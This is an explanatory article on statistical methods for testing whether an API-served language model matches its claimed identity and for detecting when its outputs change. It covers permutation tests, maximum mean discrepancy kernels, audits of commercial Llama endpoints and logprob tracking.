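# Statistical tests of model identity and change-point detection for API-served language models

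## What is being tested, and what an API lets the tester see

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a provider through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The provider chooses which model runs, in what form and on which machines, and can change any of this without notice. Statistical tests of model identity are methods for judging, from the answers alone, whether an API serves the model that its provider names. Change-point detection is used to judge whether the answers have started to come from something different, and since when. Both are applied to an endpoint, which is one address where one provider serves one named model. A popular model may have many endpoints, and they may behave differently. A probe is a prompt sent only to test an endpoint.

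### Two documented cases

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. One, a routing error, sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ran into it at least once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other two: a misconfiguration of servers built on Google's TPU chips, which corrupted the output of three Claude models, and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

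According to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on Anthropic's status page, the routing error lasted from August 5 to September 4. It affected only some requests, which helps explain why it lasted so long in a heavily used service. While 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent twenty requests had an 85% chance of missing the faulty servers, if routing was random.

Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it explained to users inside the product. The other two causes are closer to what a tester worries about. From March 26 until April 10, a caching bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for more than an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added a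 line to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's text, to shorten replies. One evaluation later showed that the line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a tester probing the Claude API during those weeks would have correctly found no change, even though the product built on it got worse. A tester sending probes through Claude Code would still have missed the caching bug unless they had first left a session idle for an hour. A test result applies only to the path the probes took and the conditions under which the tester sent them.

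### From a prompt to a distribution

User reports are hard to interpret partly because an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score called a logit, $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

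Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss in one word, the logit of "heads" exceeds that of "tails" by 1.39, and every other token has negligible probability. The model answers "heads" 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 94% of the time at 0.5. At 0.1, it answers "tails" about once in a million draws.

The server draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text so far and repeats the computation for the next. The probability of a whole completion $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

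$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Llama 3, a Meta model with published weights, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are $128{,}256^{250}$ possible strings of 250 tokens. At temperature 1, two long answers from the same model will almost never match, so one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. An unchanged model keeps the same distribution over answers, but a tester sees only samples from that distribution.

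Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to remove randomness from the output. The model should then always pick its top token, but real servers do not compute exactly the same logits every time, so even an unchanged model's output can vary. Worse, a temperature of zero hides changes that leave the top token the same. If an update cut the probability of "heads" from 80% to 60%, the model would still output "heads".

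Early work compared scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou studied drift in commercial APIs in 2022 and 2023. Their 2023 study put a fixed set of questions to a service on different dates and compared the results, an approach that is still a baseline for newer methods. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object to audits that rely on short-answer benchmarks. Such audits usually take only the top token at each step, and they cover a small part of what people use models for. Accuracy is also a coarse summary, because two quite different models can get the same number of questions right.

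Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter standard that later work has largely adopted. Let $\pi$ be the tester's distribution over prompts, $P$ the reference model's distribution over completions, and $Q$ the endpoint's. The hypothesis under test, written $H_0$, is that the two models give every completion $y$ the same probability on every prompt $x$ that the tester might send:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{whenever } \pi(x) > 0$$

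$H_0$ covers only prompts drawn from $\pi$. If the tester's prompts are all in English, an endpoint that has changed only in its responses to Russian prompts still satisfies $H_0$.

### A test on twenty answers

The coin-toss prompt illustrates how a test of $H_0$ works. Suppose a tester sent it ten times last week and got eight "heads" and two "tails". Those ten answers are the reference sample. Today the tester sends it ten more times and gets three "heads" and seven "tails". The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers came from the same distribution and the difference of five heads is due to chance.

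If the null hypothesis holds, every way of dividing the twenty answers into ten labeled "last week" and ten labeled "today" was equally likely. The tester can therefore write the answers on twenty cards, shuffle them, deal two hands of ten and count the heads in each. Of the 184,756 possible deals, 12,892 produce a gap of five or more in either direction. The p-value is the ratio of these numbers, 0.07. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The probability that nothing has changed is a different quantity, which also depends on how often endpoints change.

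A permutation test suits language models because it does not require a theory of how the answers are distributed. It does require the answers to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and a server whose behavior varies from hour to hour can violate that condition even if the model has not changed.

Before looking at the data, the tester should fix a false-positive rate, $\alpha$, the share of unchanged endpoints that the test may wrongly reject. At the customary 5%, a p-value of 0.07 is not enough to reject, but it does not show that the endpoint is unchanged, because the test may have had low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real change. If the true rate of "heads" had fallen from 80% to 30%, a drastic change, a test with ten answers on each side would detect it only 43% of the time. With twenty answers on each side, the power rises to 85%, and the same proportions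 as before (sixteen heads against six) give a p-value of 0.004.

Real tests replace the count of heads with a statistic $S$ that measures how far apart two collections of text, or of probabilities, lie. The possible reshuffles are then too many to list, so the tester draws $B$ of them at random, computes the statistic $S^{(b)}$ for each, and estimates the p-value as

$$\hat p = \frac{K}{B}$$

where $K$ is the number of reshuffles whose statistic $S^{(b)}$ is at least as large as the real one. Many programs add one to both the count and $B$, because the real division is itself one of the possible deals and a p-value of exactly zero makes no sense. A tester who can draw freely from the reference model has an alternative, which Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments: draw both samples from the reference many times over and see how large $S$ gets. Permutation saves those extra draws,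 at a possible cost in power.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Someone who runs the test every hour on an unchanged endpoint should expect about one false alarm a day.

### Three questions, three reference samples

The arithmetic is the same whatever the reference sample is, but the meaning of a rejection is not.

A tester may want to know whether an endpoint matches a trusted copy of the model. The tester, or someone the tester relies on, runs that copy with the same prompts and settings to produce a reference sample. Because Meta publishes the Llama weights, Gao and colleagues could test 31 endpoints this way in the summer of 2024, across nine providers and four Llama models. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At a 5% false-positive rate, chance would account for one or two failures among 31 faithful endpoints, so most of the eleven are probably real.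 A failure means that the endpoint's outputs differ from those of the released weights on the chosen prompts. It does not establish fraud or worse answers, though a few endpoints differed from the reference more than an entirely different language model would have.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT. The nearest substitute is the developer's own endpoint, which a tester can compare with the endpoint of a cloud company that resells the model. If the two differ, the tester cannot tell from the test which one departs from the model the developer intended.

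Anyone can test whether an endpoint, serving an open or closed model, still matches its behavior from last week, provided they saved some of its answers at the time. Those answers are the reference sample. A rejection means that something between the tester's prompt and the returned text has changed since then. Passing does not show which model the provider is serving, because a provider that has served a cheaper model than advertised since the endpoint opened will also pass.

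The remaining question is which known model is answering, which matters when an endpoint has no name or a doubtful one. The tester needs a library of reference samples, one for each candidate, and the task is closer to classification than to a single test. Rejecting one candidate rules out only that candidate, in the form the tester sampled. The closest match may still be wrong, because the true model may be missing from the library and models from the same family tend to resemble each other.

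### What can change

A request passes through several stages, and a change at any of them can shift the distribution of answers. First a router picks a server, possibly one with the wrong configuration, as in Anthropic's case. The server wraps the user's text in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and usually puts a system prompt in front. A mistake in either changes the model's input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X got a version with a modified system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

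A provider can also change the model itself by replacing the weights, fine-tuning them (training them further on new data), pruning some of them away, or quantizing them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save money. An attacker could insert a backdoor. Changes to the inference software or hardware, such as a new compiler, a different version of a graphics library or another type of chip, alter the arithmetic slightly. The provider can also change the decoding settings, such as the temperature and any limit on which tokens are eligible, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern planted in the text so that the provider can recognise it later.

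Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count a change of chip as a change, because any systematic difference can break an application or spoil an experiment, whatever its origin. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines the null hypothesis more narrowly, as equality of the model's parameters before and after, and by that definition an alarm over new hardware would be false. In practice, that paper also aims to detect changes of any origin. The choice of definition doesn't affect the test, which has only outputs to work with, but it matters a good deal for what a tester can tell a provider afterwards. A rejection justifies saying that the outputs have shifted, but not that the provider has swapped the model.

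### Three levels of access

The 2026 paper classifies methods as white-box, grey-box or black-box by what the tester can see, which affects how much the tester can learn from each query.

White-box methods work only for models whose weights the tester has. With a copy of the weights, the tester can generate a reference sample of any size and compute which prompts' outputs would change most if the model changed. The endpoint itself still returns only what it did before.

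Grey-box methods use log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Some APIs return them for the few most likely tokens at each step. In the coin-toss example, a tester who sees only text needs 100 answers to estimate the 80% probability of "heads" with a standard error of about four percentage points. A single logprob of −0.22 for "heads" gives that probability directly, apart from small server fluctuations. However, many endpoints don't return logprobs. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues requested them across OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach, usually 5 to 20 per output token.

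For the other 77%, the tester has only black-box access and must work from the output text. Each query yields one draw from a distribution the tester never sees, so the number of queries a test needs depends on how much information it can extract from each draw.

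## Comparing two samples of text with maximum mean discrepancy

A tester with black-box access has one sample of text from the reference model and one from the endpoint, and hardly any answer repeats within either sample. Counting heads worked for the coin toss because only two answers were possible. For longer text, Gao and colleagues replace the count with a similarity score. If the endpoint serves the reference model, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other. If the model has changed, answers from different samples will tend to be less alike than answers from the same sample. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that Arthur Gretton and colleagues described in 2012, measures how much less alike they are. Gao and colleagues call the procedure Model Equality Testing.

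### From pairs of answers to a p-value

The tester draws $N$ prompts at random from $\pi$ and collects one completion for each from the reference, then draws $N$ more and sends them to the endpoint. Each observation is a pair $z = (x, y)$ of a prompt and its completion. A kernel is a function that gives any two observations a similarity score. In the kernels that Gao and colleagues use, answers to different prompts always score zero:

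$$k(z, z') = \begin{cases} \tilde k(y, y') & \text{if } x = x' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde k$ is a second kernel, which compares the completions alone. The MMD between the reference distribution $P$ and the endpoint's distribution $Q$ is then

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P,\, z' \sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

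The first term is the average similarity of two observations from the reference, and the second is the same average for the endpoint. The third is the average similarity between one observation from the reference and one from the endpoint, doubled to balance the other two terms. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The tester has samples instead of distributions, so the test statistic is an estimate. With $z_i$ for the reference observations and $z'_i$ for the endpoint's, it is

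$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i, z_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} k(z'_i, z'_j)\right] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} k(z_i, z'_j)$$

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each observation with itself. Those comparisons always give a high score, so including them would make each sample look more uniform than it is. Without them, the estimate averages zero when nothing has changed, which means it is often negative.

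A large estimate is evidence of a change, and either of the procedures described earlier converts it into a p-value. Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference for their main results. When they repeated the experiments on two models using permutations instead, the power was similar. Permutation is also quick, because the tester computes each pairwise similarity once and then only relabels the pairs as "within" or "between" samples.

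### A worked example

Suppose we test a single prompt, with a vocabulary of four tokens (A, B, C and D) and completions two tokens long. The reference returns AB, AB and AC, and the endpoint returns AC, DC and DC. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which their tokens match, so AB and AC score 1, and AB and DC score 0.

Within the reference sample, the three pairs score 2, 1 and 1, an average of 4/3. The endpoint's three pairs also average 4/3. The nine pairs that cross between the samples score 6 in total, an average of 2/3. The estimate is therefore

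$$\frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{3} - 2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

There are 20 ways to divide six completions into two labeled groups of three. They fall into four types:

| One group | Other group | Number of splits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AB, AC | AC, DC, DC | 4 | 4/3 |
| AB, AB, DC | AC, AC, DC | 4 | 2/9 |
| AB, AC, AC | AB, DC, DC | 4 | 2/9 |
| AB, AC, DC | AB, AC, DC | 8 | −8/9 |

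The actual split is in the top row, so no other split of these six completions scores higher. Four of the 20 splits share that score, which makes the p-value 0.2. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the estimate, so at least two splits always tie for the highest score. With three samples per group, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.1. With four per group there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.03.

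### What counts as similar

The choice of $\tilde k$ largely determines which changes the test can detect. Gao and colleagues compared three main candidates.

The one-hot kernel scores 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else:

$$\tilde k_{\text{one-hot}}(y,y') = \mathbf{1}\{y = y'\}$$

The all-substrings kernel gives credit for every run of tokens that two completions share. If $n_s(y)$ is the number of times the string $s$ occurs in $y$, then

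$$\tilde k_{\text{all}}(y,y') = \sum_{s} n_s(y)\, n_s(y')$$

The Hamming kernel, the one in the worked example, counts agreements position by position, after padding short completions to the full length $L$:

$$\tilde k_{\text{Hamming}}(y,y') = \text{number of positions } i \le L \text{ at which } y_i = y'_i$$

In theory, the Hamming kernel is the weakest of the three because the other two are universal, meaning that their MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With the one-hot kernel and a single prompt, the MMD is the sum of $(P(y) - Q(y))^2$ over every completion $y$, so any difference makes it positive, and we will detect it with a large enough sample.

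However, that sample has to be very large. Suppose two 50-token answers to the same prompt have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching exactly. A test with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each side makes 4,750 comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and about 95% of such tests would contain no match. Every similarity would then be zero, so every reshuffle would give the same estimate and the p-value would be 1 whatever the endpoint was serving. Even on the toy data, where matches are common, the one-hot kernel gives a p-value of 0.6 because it ignores the token that AC shares with AB.

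The Hamming kernel avoids this by giving each pair of 50-token completions fifty chances to agree. Written out for one prompt, its MMD is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_{v} \big(P(y_i = v) - Q(y_i = v)\big)^2$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It compares how often each token appears at each position, and ten answers already say something about that. The price is that it ignores how tokens combine. Let one model answer AB half the time and DC half the time, and let another answer AC or DB equally often. The two models never give the same answer, yet each puts A first half the time and B second half the time, so the Hamming MMD between them is exactly zero. The one-hot MMD is 1.

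The Hamming test also depends on alignment. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it rejected a hosted copy of Mistral 7B every time, while two other tests rejected it less than 20% of the time. The API was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character one place to the left. When they restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%. The first result was technically correct because the outputs did differ, but few users would care about a missing space.

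The all-substrings kernel tolerates such shifts because it counts a shared phrase wherever it occurs, but it is so slow that Gao and colleagues ran only a fifth as many simulated tests with it as with the other kernels. They also tried a kernel based on edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B only 15% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. This is probably because its score shrinks exponentially with the distance, so two texts that differ in a dozen places count as almost completely different, much as they do under the one-hot kernel.

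Exact matching works well when there are few possible answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, offer a model several equivalent software tools for a task and record which one it picks. With only four to six outcomes per prompt, matches are plentiful. Using 20 prompts and 50 samples of each, their one-hot MMD test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Finite-choice questions are also the basis of a recent audit by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

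### How well it works on known changes

Gao and colleagues measured power to detect changes they had made themselves. Each prompt gave the model the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia passage in English, German, French, Spanish or Russian and asked it to continue. Each test used 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each version being compared, or 250 per version. Completions were up to 50 tokens long and sampled at temperature 1. The team compared the model at full 32-bit precision with 16-bit (fp16), 8-bit (int8), 4-bit (nf4) and watermarked versions. For each combination, they simulated 100 tests at a 5% false-positive rate and repeated this with ten different sets of prompts.

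The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the altered versions and, except for fp16, needed far fewer samples than the other tests. On one comparable set of prompts, it detected 4-bit models 93% of the time, while the one-hot test detected them 5% of the time. The gap was smaller on programming problems, where answers repeat more often, with the one-hot test at 77% and the Hamming test at 100%. As completions grew from one token to 50, tests that count exact matches gained a little power up to about five tokens and then lost most of it, while the Hamming and all-substrings tests kept much more of theirs.

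The fp16 copies were the exception. With ten samples per prompt, the Hamming test rarely distinguished them from the originals, and its power grew slowly with more samples, although other tests could reach full power with a large enough sample. This would be expected if halving the precision shifts whole completions but barely changes the token frequencies at each position. Missing this difference may not matter much to users, who generally accept 16-bit copies as faithful.

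A median also hides a good deal of variation between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

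The figures show the power of the Hamming test at ten samples per prompt. A value near 0.05 means the test rejected the altered model no more often than an unaltered one.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test already detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't always have to guess which subject the provider trained on.

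To compare models that split text into different tokens, Gao and colleagues switched from tokens to characters, which makes the problem harder because a completion becomes a string of about 1,000 symbols. The test still detected every swap between models of different families, but it was less reliable within the Llama family. With Llama 3.1 70B as the reference, it detected Llama 3.1 8B 53% of the time and an 8-bit copy of the 70B model 99% of the time. Few customers would prefer the 8B model to the 8-bit copy, so the detection rate is a poor guide to how much a substitution harms the user.

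A tester who holds the reference weights can also compute the probability that the reference model assigns to each of the endpoint's answers. Gao and colleagues tried several tests based on these probabilities. With fewer than about 1,000 samples, the best of them beat the corresponding text-only tests. With more samples they did worse, even though they use extra information. The team attributes this to bias that arises because the tester can score only the answers that appear in the samples.

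### The 2025 retest

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reran the Hamming test on 8-bit models and got much weaker results. Their design was close to the original, with 25 random strings from multilingual Wikipedia, 50 tokens, temperature 1, a 5% false-positive rate, 100 simulated tests, and p-values from 1,000 permutations. Power was higher on 70B models, but on the smaller models it stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is no better than chance.

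This result largely agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings, although it looks like a failed replication next to their median of 77.4%. That median pools 8-bit copies with 4-bit and watermarked ones, and small models with 70B models. In the 8-bit column of the table above, their figures for models under 10 billion parameters run from 0.06 to 0.36, except for Llama 3 8B at 0.79.

The choice of prompts could explain some of what remains. In a breakdown by language, apparently for Llama 3 8B, the power to detect the 8-bit copy was 1.00 with French or Spanish prompts, 0.27 with German, 0.24 with Russian and 0.11 with English. A set of 25 prompts that happened to include few in French or Spanish would therefore detect the copy much less often than average. The use of permutations is a less likely explanation, because Gao and colleagues found it made little difference. Software may also contribute,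 since "8-bit" covers several methods of rounding weights, which don't all distort a model equally.

Other groups have also found 8-bit quantization harder to detect than 4-bit. Zhu and colleagues tested three small models with 10 prompts and 10 samples per prompt. They averaged power over endpoints that served between 0% and 100% of their answers from the quantized copy, so a score near 0.05 means the test found nothing. The MMD test scored 0.04 on 8-bit Gemma-2 9B and 0.09 on 8-bit Mistral 7B, compared with 0.21 and 0.50 on the 4-bit versions. None of the other methods they tried could reliably detect those two 8-bit copies either. Wang and colleagues ran the original Hamming test on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 50 samples per prompt, and it detected both 4-bit copies but neither 8-bit copy.

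With a few hundred samples, the test usually detects a 4-bit copy but often misses an 8-bit copy of a small model. More samples can help. For Llama 3 8B, in the harder version of the test that compares characters, increasing the samples per prompt from 10 to 50 raised the power against the 8-bit copy from 0.30 to 0.96.

### The audit of summer 2024

These limits affect the method's best-known result, that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints failed an audit in the summer of 2024. The audit required stronger evidence to fail an endpoint than the experiments did. Gao and colleagues counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They set the false-positive rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats rejected it. They also tested the smaller models on programming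 problems and general chat instructions, with completions of up to 250 tokens, and tightened the threshold to allow for the extra tests. Under these rules, chance alone would rarely produce even one failure among 31 endpoints.

All four Amazon Bedrock endpoints failed, as did all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale passed. (One of the paper's authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider learned of the results before publication.)

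The failures are more informative than the passes, because an endpoint could have served either of two small models, Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, in 8-bit form and still passed. When the team ran the same strict procedure on its own altered models, the audit caught every 4-bit copy, but it caught the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time and never caught the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B.

Some of the failures may have a cause other than quantization. In the paper's printed samples from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, three continuations of a passage about a book all name the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations vary. Gao and colleagues read this as a sign of a less random distribution. A temperature lower than the one requested would have that effect, and in their experiments the test detected a drop from 1 to 0.5 every time.

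*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same method to closed models. It compares three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, with the developers' own endpoints. In 40 of 66 comparisons across four sets of benchmark questions, the test rejected the hypothesis that the two endpoints' outputs had the same distribution. The result often depended on the questions used. For example, one service's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on competition mathematics but failed on graduate-level science. The researchers also set up six endpoints themselves, three with the advertised model and three with a substitute. The test wrongly rejected the genuine models 4.7% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.7% of the time. The miss rate was almost as high when a small open model, GLM-4-9B, replaced GPT-5, which is surprising given how easily Gao and colleagues told unrelated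 models apart.

### Distances between models

With enough data, a p-value becomes small even if the change is trivial. The MMD estimate is more useful for judging the size of a change, because it approaches a fixed distance as the sample grows. Gao and colleagues used it to map 13 language models, with 100 samples per prompt and a kernel scaled so that every text has similarity 1 with itself. Models from the same family were mostly close together, whatever their size, which suggests that training data shapes a model's output more than scale does. Llama 3 was close to Llama 3.1, for example, though some generations of GPT were not close to each other.

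On that scale, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B lay 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A tester can give a provider this kind of concrete comparison, but distance is only a rough guide to quality. On the programming problems, the Hamming MMD between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the gap in their accuracy, and it did not show which version was better. Some endpoints that differed from the reference scored higher than it did.

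Wang and colleagues found similar families in models' tool choices. In seven of the eight families with more than one member, models were on average closer to others in their family than to models outside it. The exception was Hermes, whose models one developer had fine-tuned from three different base models. Each Hermes model stayed closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models, so this kind of distance may reflect a model's base more than its brand.

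### Comparing simpler features

A tester can also reduce each text to a single number and compare the numbers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, did this with word count, the share of words longer than six letters, sentiment, vocabulary range and several other measures. For each measure they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions:

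$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

If 60% of last month's answers had at most 100 words and only 35% of today's do, $D$ is at least 0.25. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and it can detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same.

They generated fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with five OpenAI models, four of which OpenAI had retired by January 2024. With 8,800 texts per sample, word count and the share of long words separated the models just as well as far more elaborate measures did. The frequency of common verbs did not separate them reliably even with 22,000. These samples are far larger than the 250 in an MMD test, but detecting the replacement of a whole model does not require so many texts. On a measure of how poorly GPT-2, an older model, predicts each text, the smallest gap between successive models was 0.18. By the standard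 formula, that gap reaches the 5% threshold at roughly 110 texts per sample.

Testing a dozen features creates a dozen chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests. Dima and colleagues also tried Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln p$ over the tests and compares the total with a known distribution. Fisher's method assumes that the features are independent, which is doubtful for word count and vocabulary range.

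A feature test misses even more differences than the Hamming kernel, since two models that write at the same length and with the same sentiment will pass, but it can show what has changed. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to its system prompt that called it the darkest and saddest of models and told it to ignore that description. Each new review looked normal on its own, but the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Calling it the brightest and happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.48.

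## Tracking the log probabilities of a single token

If an API returns logprobs, the tester doesn't need to collect hundreds of sampled answers. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a test they call logprob tracking. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for a single output token with its top logprobs, and repeats this a few times.

### Comparing averages

Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests even if the model has not changed. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. They compare averages because checking for exact equality would raise constant false alarms.

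The tester sends $N$ requests in each of two periods. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average logprob of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and let $n$ be the number of different tokens that appear in any of the responses. The test statistic is the average absolute difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test on the $2N$ responses then gives the p-value.

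The API lists only the top few tokens, and the tokens near the bottom of the list change from request to request. If a token is missing from a response, the tester assigns it the lowest logprob in that response. Its true logprob cannot be higher, or the token would have been listed.

Suppose an API returns the top three tokens and the tester has two responses from each week. The values in italics are filled in.

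| Response | "The" | "X" | "I" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week, first | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.6 | *−2.6* |
| Last week, second | −0.6 | −1.4 | *−2.5* | −2.5 |
| This week, first | −0.9 | −1.0 | −2.5 | *−2.5* |
| This week, second | −0.8 | −1.1 | −2.3 | *−2.3* |
| Gap between weekly averages | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four gaps average 0.25, which is $S$. A gap of 0.40 means that "X" has become about 1.5 times as likely. Two responses per week are too few for a real test, because the p-value could not fall below 1/3.

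Filling in values can hide part of a change. The true logprob of "It" might have dropped to −9 this week, and the table would look the same. Filling in values does not cause extra false alarms, because the same rule applies to both periods.

### Why one token is enough

A model passes the prompt through all its layers to produce even one token, so a change to the weights in any layer can shift the logits. Fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights throughout the model. Their effect on an unrelated prompt such as "x" may be tiny, but the fluctuations in log probabilities that could hide it are also small. In sampled text, the randomness of sampling would hide the effect.

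In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. Converting logits to logprobs shifts them all by the same constant, so the researchers searched for a constant that turns every logprob back into a number that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

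### Measuring sensitivity with TinyChange

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. The changes grow by powers of two:

| Type of change | Versions | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular fine-tuning | 10 | 1 step | 512 steps |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 10 | 1 step | 512 steps |
| Pruning, by size of weight or at random | 22 | 1/1,024 of the weights | All weights |
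| Random noise added to every weight | 16 | Standard deviation $2^{-15}$ | Standard deviation 1 |

LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to them. Each fine-tuning step used one example from a collection of real conversations with GPT-4. The team chose ordinary chat data because it should barely change a model already trained for chat.

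Applying TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters produced 290 altered models. The test prompts were processed in batches with random user requests to imitate a busy server. Each original was then tested 1,000 times against itself and 1,000 times against each of its altered versions, with ten responses per prompt on each side of the comparison.

The score is the ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the team ran the Hamming MMD test and an accuracy benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

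| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 48 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | About 220,000 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | About 49,000 |

Logprob tracking is clearly more accurate than MMD, but its interval overlaps with that of the algebra questions, so its advantage over them is less certain in accuracy than in cost. The two older methods changed places when Chauvin and colleagues extended the benchmark to nine models in their 2026 paper, with the algebra questions now doing worse than MMD at detecting fine-tuning. Logprob tracking again did very well.

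The averages also depend on how many very small and very large changes the benchmark contains, so the results for a single type of change are easier to interpret. With an AUC of 0.9 as the threshold for good detection, MMD detected pruning once half the weights were removed, the algebra questions at a sixteenth, and logprob tracking at 1/1,024, the smallest amount in the benchmark. Logprob tracking also detected a single step of regular fine-tuning.

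The choice of prompt made little difference. Of the 16 prompts tested, the longest (33 tokens) gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the one-letter prompt.

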